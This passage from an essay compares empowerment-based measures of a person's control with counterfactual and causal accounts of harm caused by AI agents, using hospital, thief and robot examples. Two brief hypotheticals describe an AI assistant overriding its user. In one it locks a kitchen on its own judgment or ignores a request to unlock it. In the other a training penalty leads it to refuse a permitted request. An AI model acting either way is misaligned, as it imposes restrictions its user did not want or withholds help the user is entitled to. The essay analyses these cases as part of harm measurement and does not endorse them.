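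| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |

Survival rates can't distinguish the treatments, even though only the second does harm. Disempowerment has the same limitation because it averages gains with losses. If a helper adds a bit of control in half of all episodes and removes a bit in the other half, the bystander's average disempowerment is zero. If control were all the bystander cared about, the average harm would be half a bit.

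Nobody can both treat a patient and leave them untreated, so calculating this harm requires a causal model. In a simulator, researchers can rerun an episode with the same random events, changing only the agent's action.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if the person ends up below that level and if taking this action instead of some alternative caused the outcome instead of a better one. They use Halpern's definition of a cause, which allows other facts to be held fixed. They argue that a default action gives the wrong answer when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction, because the doctor would have done no harm if following the guidelines were the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural default here is no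 treatment.

The two accounts agree on some cases and differ on others:

| Case | Counterfactual account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Someone decides not to give a friend golf clubs | No harm, if not giving is the default | No harm, if having no clubs is the default |
| A thief robs someone just before another thief would have | Harm, leaving out the effect on the other thief | Harm |
| An officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, whom one sniper then shoots; another sniper would have shot him during a rescue | No harm by the officer | Harm by the officer |
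| A thief takes money and a stranger replaces it | Harm, leaving out the effect on the stranger | No harm, if the default is what the victim started with |

Richens and colleagues devised the last two cases as objections to the causal account. On that account, the officer counts as causing harm because a rescue would have succeeded if the second sniper had still held fire, even though that sniper would have fired. Beckers and colleagues object in turn that choosing which effects to leave out gives an analyst too much freedom to get the answer they want.

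Under either account, the stacked boxes can count as a harm only if the two robots' actions are assessed together and the bystander is worse off without the exit.

Both also need a default to compare against, and people may disagree about what it should be. Beckers and colleagues point out that withholding a tip harms a waiter where tips are expected but not where they aren't. When the comparison starts also matters, as with the game opponent that heals its victim.

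### Losses without harm, and harm without a loss

A chess player who wins fairly leaves the loser with no legal move, so the loser's control within the game falls to zero. The loser agreed to play and was not entitled to win, so this loss of control is not a harm under any sensible default.

People also ask for restrictions. Suppose someone who can choose between five rooms asks an assistant to lock the kitchen overnight so that they stop snacking. Their one-choice reading falls from 2.32 bits to 2, but they get what they wanted. If they ask the assistant to unlock it in the morning and it ignores them, the reading is still 2 bits, but the restriction is probably now a harm because they no longer want it.

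Suppose all five rooms stay open, but a robot turns off the heating in the whole building. The person can still choose between five rooms, so measured control stays at 2.32 bits. Adding temperature to the sensor doesn't change this, because five cold rooms are still five outcomes. If each room was worth 8 to the person and is now worth 3, the counterfactual harm is 5. Heitzig and Potham's measure would fall if its list of goals included being in a warm room. An assistant can even harm a person while increasing their measured control, for example by blocking the tunnel they want to enter.

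### When it helps not to know what people want

The usual reply is that empowerment is useful because it leaves values out, and Yang and colleagues call it "goal-agnostic". Both accounts of harm require someone to specify what is good for the person and what default to compare against. An investigator can measure control before knowing either, although choosing the sensor, horizon and reference policy still involves judgements about what matters.

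The measure is useful as an alarm because a designer can test hundreds of layouts without knowing who will live in the building, then look closely at the ones where somebody lost control. It is also useful when an agent's estimate of people's interests may be wrong. If an assistant locks the kitchen because it has decided that its user eats too much, it may estimate that the user benefits, but the measure still detects the loss of control. Someone can then ask the user whether they wanted the restriction.

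The argument gives much less support for using the measure to award compensation or to clear an agent of wrongdoing. Compensation depends on how much the lost option mattered, and an agent can cause harm without changing the reading, as in the cold rooms. The argument also gives weaker support for using the measure in training, where nobody checks each loss before the penalty applies. An assistant penalised for every loss of its user's control would have a reason to refuse when the user asks it to lock the kitchen.
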